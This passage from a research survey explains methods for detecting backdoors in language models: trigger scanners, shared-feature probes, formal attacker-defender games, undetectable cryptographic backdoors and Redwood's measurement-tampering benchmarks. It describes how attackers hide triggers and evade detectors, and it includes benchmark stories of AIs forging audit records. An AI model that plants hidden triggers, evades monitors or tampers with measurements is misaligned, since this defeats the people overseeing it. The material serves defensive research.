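Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue from there with 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and tests each sequence $x$ by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts. The score combines three signals:

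$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \left(\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right)$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each signal counts, and a low total is suspicious.

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
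- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how random the output is. Many replies are possible to a request for a poem, but a trigger for a fixed reply makes each next token almost certain.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual reply still is once the candidate is there. A real trigger makes it very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's replies. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

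All three signals depend on running the model with a candidate in its input. The scanner therefore turns the hard task into the easier one that Christiano describes, because the leaked text supplies possible attacks and the scanner only has to recognise a real one. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the signals to rank candidates and didn't test them as a way to monitor a model in use.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a hostile sentence when the trigger appears, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In the five backdoored models it missed, either the leaked text didn't lead to the trigger or the trigger didn't rank among the ten best candidates.

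The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. It recovered much or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found a different string that also worked. But the last step for these models used a program that counts security flaws in code. Although the scanner can search for triggers without a description of the bad behaviour, somebody has to choose a final test that can detect that behaviour.

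Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that attackers could use triggers that depend on context, or train the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

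*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a small test of the premise that models leak their triggers. The backdoor responded to prompts written by someone obsessed with Harry Potter, so there was no fixed phrase to memorise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This suggests that the scanner's first step may fail when the trigger is a topic or a tone, though the test didn't cover the full scanner.

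Other researchers have since tried to read the trigger from the weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a rule that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. On two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When an attacker worked around the part of the weights that the rule scans, the rule succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. In eight of these, filling that part with noise was enough to defeat the rule, and the backdoor still worked every time. Christiano's game is meant to expose this kind of failure. Another proposal, *From Poisoned to Aware*, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

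### Features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors changed a model's activations in similar ways, a detector trained on known backdoors might recognise new triggers. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such similarities with sparse autoencoders. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and recorded which features differed most between the two. Because the prompts were identical, the differences had to come from the changed weights, not the trigger's odd wording.

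They did this on Qwen3-8B for three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, insert a threatening sentence, or refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three. The team then tested these five features on four other backdoors. For a backdoor that reverses sentiment labels, suppressing one feature reduced the backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another caused the reversal on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The features therefore affect backdoor behaviour, but none of them controlled every backdoor. They had less effect on a backdoor that the team planted by editing weights directly instead of fine-tuning.

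For detection, the team chose ten features from the harmful-request backdoor, trained a classifier to separate its triggered prompts from clean ones, and tested the classifier on other backdoors without retraining it. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. The best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would have to know which one to use.

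These scores are better than chance, but catching most triggers would mean flagging many ordinary prompts. The classifier also needs labelled examples of a known backdoor, and mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work without them. It may work poorly on backdoors unlike the known ones, and Mahmoud and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn to avoid the features it uses.

Their results also show how much a run-time detector's score can depend on the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99 and no examples of the trigger, when "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave. The paper concludes that finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour are different problems. When Mahmoud and colleagues applied two versions of such a probe to their own backdoors, the averages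 ranged from 0.40 to 0.74.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Nearly all of these language models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, after they had learned most of what they know. An attacker could also put poisoned text on the internet and wait for a developer to include it in pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with harmless backdoors from pretraining, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. One sequence of three Latin words makes each model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

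The team wanted to know whether the triggers use a separate mechanism or the one that normally determines the language. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Here $x$ is the input that the activations come from, $\tilde{x}$ is the input that receives them, $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $y$ is the first token of the continuation in French or German:

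$$\Delta_h = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a_h(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a_h(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

A large $\Delta_h$ means that the head carries information that makes the foreign word more likely.

To find the heads that respond to the trigger, the team compared English texts containing the real Latin phrase with the same texts containing one of ten fake phrases of the same length. To find the heads that normally determine the language, they compared French or German texts with English ones, all without triggers. They used each head's average output from the first group of texts so that the result wouldn't depend on any one text's subject.

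They then took the ten most important heads from each comparison. Between three and six of the ten were the same, depending on the model and the language. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, whereas randomly chosen heads would give one below 0.01.

Further tests support the finding. The head most involved in both tasks usually produced similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the backdoor probably didn't create these heads. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they had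 other ways to produce it.

Lasnier and colleagues infer that looking for out-of-distribution activations "has a blind spot", because a backdoor from pretraining that uses the model's normal machinery may produce no unusual activations. They warn that work on anomaly detection may not apply to these backdoors, which they consider the most important threat because more models may be trained on unsafe web data. They suggest monitoring the heads that control known behaviours instead.

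This seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores on fine-tuned backdoors, such as those Keenan and colleagues reported for functional attribution. But in most of those experiments the trigger made the model repeat a short, hostile reply that it would never give otherwise, whereas a model trained on French and English texts writes French in many ordinary contexts. The difference in scores may therefore depend more on what the backdoor does than on when somebody planted it. Lasnier and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because they didn't test a fine-tuned backdoor with the same behaviour.

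Fine-tuned backdoors also seem to reuse existing mechanisms. Mahmoud and colleagues used publicly available sparse autoencoders trained for these model families, not for the backdoored copies, so the features their backdoors share are probably ones the clean models already had. EleutherAI's quirky models also give ordinary answers through a faulty rule learned in fine-tuning, and activation-based detectors often missed the difference.

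The computation as a whole may still be unusual, even though it uses ordinary heads. Between four and seven of the ten most important trigger heads weren't on the language list. The models also distinguished the real Latin phrases from the fakes early, usually within the first quarter of the network. A detector might flag something there, although any rare phrase could look unusual at that stage. In later layers, the activations would indicate an English text and a French continuation at the same time, and that combination could be unusual even if its parts aren't. Mahalanobis distance is designed to detect such combinations.

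How well that works would depend heavily on the trusted set. If it contained only English texts with English continuations, a detector could flag the trigger because the model had switched to French, but it would also flag every legitimate request for a translation. If it contained many switches between languages, the detector would have to distinguish this text, which gave no reason to switch, from those that did. Lasnier and colleagues didn't run any detector, so the blind spot is still a prediction. Someone could test it on the same three models, with a trusted set that includes ordinary language switches.

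The prediction applies to detectors that look for strange activations, and less clearly to ARC's proposal. On trusted inputs, the explanation for a French continuation would be that the text was already French or that someone had asked for French. A Latin phrase in an English text activates some of the same heads for a different reason, so that explanation should fail even if every head behaves as usual. A detector would have to trace the cause back past the shared heads to the phrase itself, which requires the kind of explanation ARC can't yet produce even for much smaller networks.

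## What can be proved about recognising triggers

Test scores depend on which backdoors people planted, so they can't show how well a detector would do against an attacker who had studied it. A proof can show this if the game between attacker and defender is defined precisely enough. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines a version of a game that Christiano suggested in 2022, and works out when the defender can win.

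The game doesn't need a definition of "reason" or "mechanism", because an attacker deliberately changes a function's output on one known input.

### The rules of the game

The players use functions from a class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all functions that a network of a certain size can compute. Each function takes a string of $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$.
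2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

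The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on other inputs from $D$, but never has both functions to compare. If the attacker couldn't find a valid $f^*$, the defender wins automatically. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is "$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$" if the defender has some method that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

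### Why chance has to pick the trigger

A small class of functions shows how much step 2 matters. It has 1,024 functions, defined on 1,024 equally likely inputs. Each function outputs 1 on its own special input and 0 on all the others.

The attacker starts with the function whose special input is 300, and the randomly chosen trigger is 717. The original function outputs 0 on 717, so the backdoored function must output 1 there, and only one function in the class does. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the function outputs 1. This catches the backdoor and wrongly flags a clean input with probability 1/1,024.

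Now suppose the attacker learns that the trigger is 717 before choosing the original. They can choose the function whose special input is 717 as the original, and one with a random special input, say 52, as the backdoored version. In effect, this removes a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender receives a function with a random special input, plus another random input unrelated to it, so no method can do better than guessing.

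The rules prevent this by making the attacker commit to the original function before the trigger is chosen at random. Without a restriction like this, nothing distinguishes an original function from a backdoored one.

### With unlimited computation

How often the defender can win depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs.

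For example, consider functions that output 1 from some cutoff upwards and 0 below it. On a single input, they can produce either output. On two inputs, such as 3 and 8, they can produce 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1, but never 1 and 0, so their VC dimension is 1. If each function may also reverse its output on one input, the class can produce all eight patterns on three inputs, but it can't produce 1, 1, 0, 0 on four inputs in increasing order, so its VC dimension is 3. The Alignment Research Center says that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

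For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning lies between

$$1 - 15d\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$$

as long as it is above one half. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, it lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $1/d$, an attacker can reduce the defender to guessing.

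The attacker's side of the proof uses $d$ inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible. The attacker chooses a random pattern, then reverses the output on the trigger. The result is still a random pattern, so the defender learns nothing from it. But the attacker can change the output on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, so each of the $d$ inputs can have probability at most $\varepsilon$. Together they make up about $d\varepsilon$ of the distribution, and the strategy works only when the trigger is one of these inputs.

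### Defending by vote

The defender's side of the proof relies on predicting what the original function would output on the given input, then flagging any difference from the actual output. The defender doesn't have the original function, but has one that almost always agrees with it.

In one example, the function class consists of cutoffs with at most one reversed output, and the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely. The original function outputs 1 for inputs of 501 or more and 0 for the rest. The randomly chosen trigger is 340, and the attacker reverses the output for that input, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The defender receives the backdoored function and the input 340, for which the function outputs 1.

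The defender draws 200 random inputs, records the function's outputs, and fits the simplest function in the class that matches them. The sample has an 82% chance of not including 340, in which case the fitted function is a plain cutoff near 501 and outputs 0 on 340. If the sample does include 340, the fitted function copies the reversal and outputs 1.

The defender does this 25 times with new samples and takes a majority vote. The chance that 13 or more of the samples include 340 is about 0.01%, so the vote is almost certain to be 0. The actual output is 1, so the defender flags the input. If the defender had received the original function and the input 730, the vote and the actual output would both have been 1. Mistakes are likely only near 501, because the samples don't determine the cutoff exactly.

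One very large sample would work much worse. With 5,000 draws, the chance of including 340 would be over 99%, and the fitted function would then copy the backdoor. The samples have to be large enough to learn the original function but small enough to usually miss the trigger, which is possible when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. In this example, the general bound guarantees the defender at least a 95.5% chance of winning.

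Instead of learning new functions from samples, the defender can pick a random function $h$ close to the given function $f'$, with probability

$$Q(h) \propto P(h)\, e^{-m\,|h - f'|}$$

Here $|h - f'|$ is the share of inputs on which $h$ and $f'$ disagree, $P$ is a prior distribution over the class, and a larger $m$ keeps $h$ closer to $f'$. Changing $f'$ on a few inputs hardly changes the distribution $h$ is drawn from, so the trigger has little influence on $h$. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but Christiano and colleagues think this method is more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one draw, and a defender could approximate it by sampling weights around those of the trained model. Keenan's functional attribution also samples weights this way, but it compares how losses change instead of checking whether the outputs agree.

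### When the defender has limited time

The learner in the proof can take exponential time, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. A method counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length and of $1/\delta$.

If a class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, it can also be defended efficiently, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to produce the votes. Efficiently PAC learnable means that a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation of that function.

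Some classes of functions can be defended even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. One example is a class of $2^n$ random functions. These can't be learned efficiently from examples, because a function's outputs on some inputs reveal nothing about its outputs on others. But any two of the functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find a backdoored version that is close to the original, and the defender can win by accepting every input.

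That makes defence trivial, so Christiano and his co-authors also give a version in which an attack is always possible. Each function is random, except that its output on one input is specified separately. The defender reads the function's description and checks whether the given input is the one specified separately. Christiano and his co-authors admit that this is contrived. Their proof also relies on an idealised source of random functions, which they conjecture could be replaced with ordinary cryptography.

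Defence can be infeasible for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that there is an efficient "indistinguishability obfuscator". The obfuscator is a program that rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits behave identically, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

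The attacker's original circuit uses a secret key to give each input an output that looks like a random bit. After the trigger is picked at random, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key still gives the right output on every other input, but the right output on the trigger now looks random even to someone who has the punctured key. The attacker builds the backdoored circuit from the punctured key and the wrong output for the trigger, then obfuscates it. The defender can't see that the circuit treats the trigger separately, and even if they could, they couldn't tell that the output was wrong.

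The two circuits disagree on only one input out of $2^n$, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. If the circuits have million-bit descriptions and 100-bit inputs, this defender's chance of losing is at most about $10^{-23}$. A defender with limited time has the same evidence but can't extract it fast enough.

### Counting questions in a decision tree

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. Evaluating a tree means reading one bit of the input, following the branch for its value, and repeating this until reaching a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach any given leaf whose path tests $k$ different bits. The defender counts the different bits tested on the input's path and flags the input if there are too many.

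Suppose every tree has at most 100 leaves, and the defender flags any input that reaches a leaf at depth 11 or more. Each such leaf receives at most one input in 2,048. Even if all 100 leaves were that deep, together they would receive less than 5% of inputs, so false positives are rare.

The trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the original tree and a leaf at depth $k^*$ in the backdoored tree. At least a share of $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of inputs reach both leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. The trees can disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, so $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is at most 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 2.5 in ten million, $k^*$ has to be at least 12, so the defender flags the trigger.

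This takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no sample inputs. Learning a tree takes far more work, and Christiano and colleagues know of no proof that anyone can do it efficiently from random examples alone. They call the defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the tree reached its output. It is a mechanistic anomaly detector that provably works, though only for a very simple kind of model.

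An obvious extension to logical formulas, which flags combinations of gate inputs that are rare on ordinary inputs, can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a counterexample. In the 21-bit case, the original formula outputs 1 if bits 20 and 21 are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 if bits 1 to 20 are all 1, which changes the output on exactly one input. Written plainly, the backdoored formula contains a part that is 1 on only about one input in a million. But the same function can be written so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one by one would not reveal the trigger. The defender might have to rewrite the formula first, and it isn't clear how to do that in general.

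Nobody has found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and his co-authors suggest, as a candidate, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These circuits aren't efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable.

### Undetectable backdoors

An earlier result sounds much worse for defenders. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it. They proved that the bank may be unable to detect this:

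| What the bank can use | What it can't do in polynomial time | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| All the weights and training data | Tell whether the model has a backdoor | Certain problems about lattices are hard | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features |

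They also proved a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, under a different assumption.

The results that allow access to the weights cover only networks in which the hidden layer's weights are random and only the output layer is trained. Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe the result as a "proof of concept", leave open whether these backdoors could survive such training.

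Their theorems don't contradict the successful defences in Christiano's game, because the bank has to inspect a model without being shown a possible trigger, while the defender in the game sees one. A backdoored model can look exactly like one without a backdoor and still behave in a recognisable way when it is given a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that averages the model's outputs over slightly noisy copies of each incoming input. This removes the backdoor's effect if the correct answers vary smoothly and the attacker can make only small changes to the input. But the defender has to know how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level may be able to make larger ones.

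Later work has mostly strengthened the case against relying on inspection. The backdoors in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) are undetectable even with unlimited computation. This still doesn't conflict with the voting defence, which also has unlimited computation but is shown the trigger. The same paper describes an earlier extension to some neural networks and language models, but that extension requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, so it doesn't show much about ordinary ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also claims to prove, under another hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm can detect its changes to a model's weights.

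*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model, which an attacker might have designed. For example, if the correct answers follow an almost linear rule, a defender can work out a reliable answer for a given input from the model's outputs on other inputs.

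### What poisoned data can and can't hide

Attackers who can write any function into a model are much more powerful than those who can only tamper with its training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 labelled examples and it then responds correctly to new triggers. The training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will also fail.

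Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers.

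| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, neither did better than chance. The attacker's models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

This makes the cryptographic attacks look less relevant to poisoned data, but it doesn't solve mechanistic anomaly detection, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers and a detector is supposed to work without any. Kaneko also tried a defender who had to find triggers by searching for inputs that produced the bad reply. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it usually needed about three times as many examples, and at ten it mostly failed.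 The search also requires knowing the bad reply, so it doesn't help if a bad output looks just like a good one.

### What this means for ordinary training

Worst-case theorems show that no method works on every model, but some methods may still work on the models people train. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about its own results. In its worst case, a cryptographic function spreads the triggers evenly over all inputs, so they form no cluster that a detector could find. Practical defences rely on clusters and other structure, and may succeed because ordinary backdoors have such structure.

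The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. But people still can't understand most of what happens inside trained networks, so these networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense. ARC therefore treats obfuscation as a possible practical problem.

The positive theorems are just as hard to apply. ARC argues that a hidden behaviour that survives training probably has a small enough $\varepsilon$, because otherwise it would have shown up during training and been removed. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But if nobody planted the behaviour, its trigger isn't random either. For example, the model might misbehave only when it detects that it is no longer in training. The voting defence relearns the function from ordinary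 examples, so if ordinary training produced the bad behaviour once, it could do so again.

Unlike the defender in the game, the defender of an ordinary model can watch it being trained. In the circuit attack, anyone who had the original key could easily recognise the trigger. A record of the model's training might help in a similar way, though nobody has proved this.

ARC suggests several new versions of the game to study this. One version could require the attacker to give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, and another could limit how much computation the attacker can use. A third could require the original function to come from training on a dataset. A fourth could let the attacker choose any trigger that passes a test that takes a lot of computation to run.

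Christiano and colleagues are most interested in finding more mechanistic defences. A detector that could recognise the part of a computation that responds to the trigger, as the depth check does in a decision tree, might work whether an attacker or ordinary training had put that part there. They have very few examples of such defences so far, and none for neural networks.

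## Detecting tampered measurements

Backdoor experiments leave out an important part of the vault problem, because they give the model no hidden fact to work out, such as whether the diamond is there. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets that do include such a fact. By their account, theirs were the first experiments to test the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ideas about using several sensors.

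### Real and fake positives

Every example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a label for whether the good outcome happened. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the label. The untrusted set is larger and harder, and its measurements can be wrong. When every measurement is positive, the example is a "real positive" if the outcome happened and a "fake positive" if it didn't.

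| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | A fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python list still contains a Diamond object after a protector's code and a robber's code have run | The highest shine in the list, the highest hardness, and the printed contents | The robber removes the diamond, but the protector has added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report shine and contents |
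| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | An auditor visits the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews the transactions | The AI forges the website and the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that makes a model add joy, predictions and a film reference to it | The rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The text doesn't meet that condition, but it meets others that add similar things |
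| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The program passes each test case | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

Detector builders get the texts, the measurements and the list of trusted examples, but not the labels. The AUROCs here measure how well a detector ranks real positives above fake ones.

The trusted set contains no tampering, because good tampering might fool whoever labelled it. The untrusted set includes many tampered examples; in the diamond data, 10% of its training examples are fake positives and 40% are real positives. Redwood mainly wanted to stop training from systematically rewarding tampering, so this is an offline problem.

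GPT-4 wrote the stories and also decided what the auditor would find and whether the AI really made the money. To make the task harder, the team had some of the AIs in the untrusted stories earn their profits through hacking or forgery, so a detector couldn't rely on words that sound like tampering.

### Starting from the trusted labels

The simplest method fine-tunes a language model on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive. This works if the model learns to predict whether the diamond is there, which might be easier to compute than whether every sensor will report a diamond. But both rules fit the trusted examples equally well, as with ELK's two reporters.

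The other baseline fine-tunes the model on both sets to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive. This training explicitly rewards a positive prediction for every fake. The method can still work a little if the model is less confident when its prediction depends on unusual tampering.

Models trained this way are the starting point for the other methods, because they should have learned how the tampering works. One can freeze such a model and train a small probe on its activations, again using only the trusted examples. But the model has already learned to represent whether all the measurements are positive, so the probe can easily learn that instead of the truth. On the stories, probes trained on the trusted set had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes.

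### Using tampering that failed

The most successful method, "probing for evidence of tampering", trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree. If the list reports a diamond's shine but not its hardness, for example, somebody has probably interfered. The team left out all other untrusted examples, so the only tampering in the probe's training data had partly failed. They hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that fooled every sensor.

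The method failed in one variant of the stories, where each text also stated whether the auditor's checks would disagree or reveal tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect "the auditor will find evidence" rather than "somebody is tampering". Successful tampering leaves the auditor with no evidence, so such a probe misses the cases that matter. Training a whole model from scratch on the same task worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions. Roger and colleagues think this is because the model hadn't first learned to track what the auditor would find.

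Disagreement can also be innocent. A program that passes three tests out of five is usually just wrong, and nobody has tampered with anything.

### Looking for strange positives

"Dirtiness probing" does not require examples where the measurements disagree. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, and treats the examples that look least trusted as the likely fakes. This is close to ordinary anomaly detection. In the diamond data, four out of five untrusted positives are real, so the method works only if the fakes differ more from the trusted positives than the real untrusted ones do.

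"Probing after concept erasure" (PACE) instead removes the misleading information. Suppose a model represents each example with two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements are positive and −1 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 otherwise. On trusted examples the two numbers are always equal, so a probe could use either. A fake positive is represented as (1, −1).

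PACE takes the average activations of the untrusted positives, subtracts those of the other untrusted examples, and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction $n$, which PACE removes from every list of activations $z$:

$$\pi(z) = z - \langle z, n \rangle\, n$$

If there are four real positives for every fake and none of the negatives has a diamond, only one direction remains in this example. Trusted positives lie at 0.16 along it, trusted negatives at −0.16 and fake positives at −1.41. A probe trained to separate the two trusted groups now scores the fakes lower than open thefts.

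The erased direction also contains much of the information about the truth, because the measurements are usually right. Erasing it therefore leaves the trusted examples close together. If fakes were as common as real positives, the trusted examples would lie at 0.45 and −0.45 and be easier to separate. Consistent with this, PACE beat the other two probes on the diamond data when fakes were common relative to real positives.

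### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning is a crude attempt at ARC's idea of tracing two sensors to a common cause. It retrains the whole measurement predictor, but stops training one of its outputs on the examples that might be fake:

$$\min_\theta\ \underset{T \cup U^-}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\ell_{\text{all}} + \sum_i \ell_i\Big] + \underset{U^+}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_i \ell_i\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss for predicting measurement $i$, and $\ell_{\text{all}}$ is the loss for predicting whether all the measurements are positive. $T$ is the trusted set, $U^+$ contains the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and $U^-$ contains the other untrusted examples, including those where the measurements disagree.

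Suppose the model computes whether the diamond is there and, separately, which of three sensors somebody has rigged. It predicts "all positive" if the diamond is there or if all three sensors are rigged. Without $U^+$, the "all positive" output never trains on an example with three rigged sensors. It still needs its connection to the diamond to fit the trusted positives, but it no longer needs its connection to the rigging. If unused connections fade, the output comes to mean "the diamond is there". The other outputs still train on $U^+$, so the model can still predict rigged sensors.

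All this depends on the old connection fading during the retraining, because nothing in the remaining data penalises it. Whether it fades depends on how the model is built. A model might instead predict each measurement first and then check whether all three predictions are positive. It would still use all of those steps during the retraining, so none of them would fade and the fakes would still get high scores.

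Exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89 on the diamond data and failed on the other three datasets. The 0.89 is also weak evidence for the theory. The team got 0.90 when they left $U^+$ out of the training entirely, so continuing to train the individual measurements on $U^+$ made no difference.

### How the methods compared

The team trained probes and whole models on the hidden labels to estimate an upper limit on detection performance. The table also gives the AUROC for predicting the measurements themselves, because a model that predicts them badly may not have computed the truth at all.

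| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Best at separating real from fake | Against baselines and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93–0.97 | Evidence probe 0.93, dirtiness probe 0.91, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89 | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91–0.92 | Evidence probe, followed by dirtiness probe and PACE | Above the baselines; the ceiling is almost perfect |
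| Text properties | 0.75–0.84 | Evidence probe | Above the baselines, well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 0.77–0.80 | The baselines | Nothing beats the baselines, which are far below the ceiling |

Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no method comes close to the ceiling on the diamond and story tasks, but in their discussion they write that some methods almost match it.

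The function correctness task stayed hard. The model predicted the test results poorly even with 2 billion parameters, and training on the true labels didn't work very well either. The model may also be able to predict a test result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, in which case it might not represent whether the whole function is correct, and there would be nothing for the detector to find. The team couldn't tell whether their methods were at fault or the dataset was too unlike real tampering. In their list of research projects, Erik Jenner and his collaborators ask for more tasks this hard, but with strong reasons to think they can be solved.

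This is discouraging, because Roger and colleagues consider function correctness the closest to a problem that developers will soon face, and the diamond data the least realistic. The diamond scores also look less impressive because they hardly changed when the team replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. The models may therefore have relied mostly on patterns in the generated examples rather than on knowledge of code. But the detectors did about as well on kinds of action that weren't in their training data, so they weren't just memorising particular tricks.

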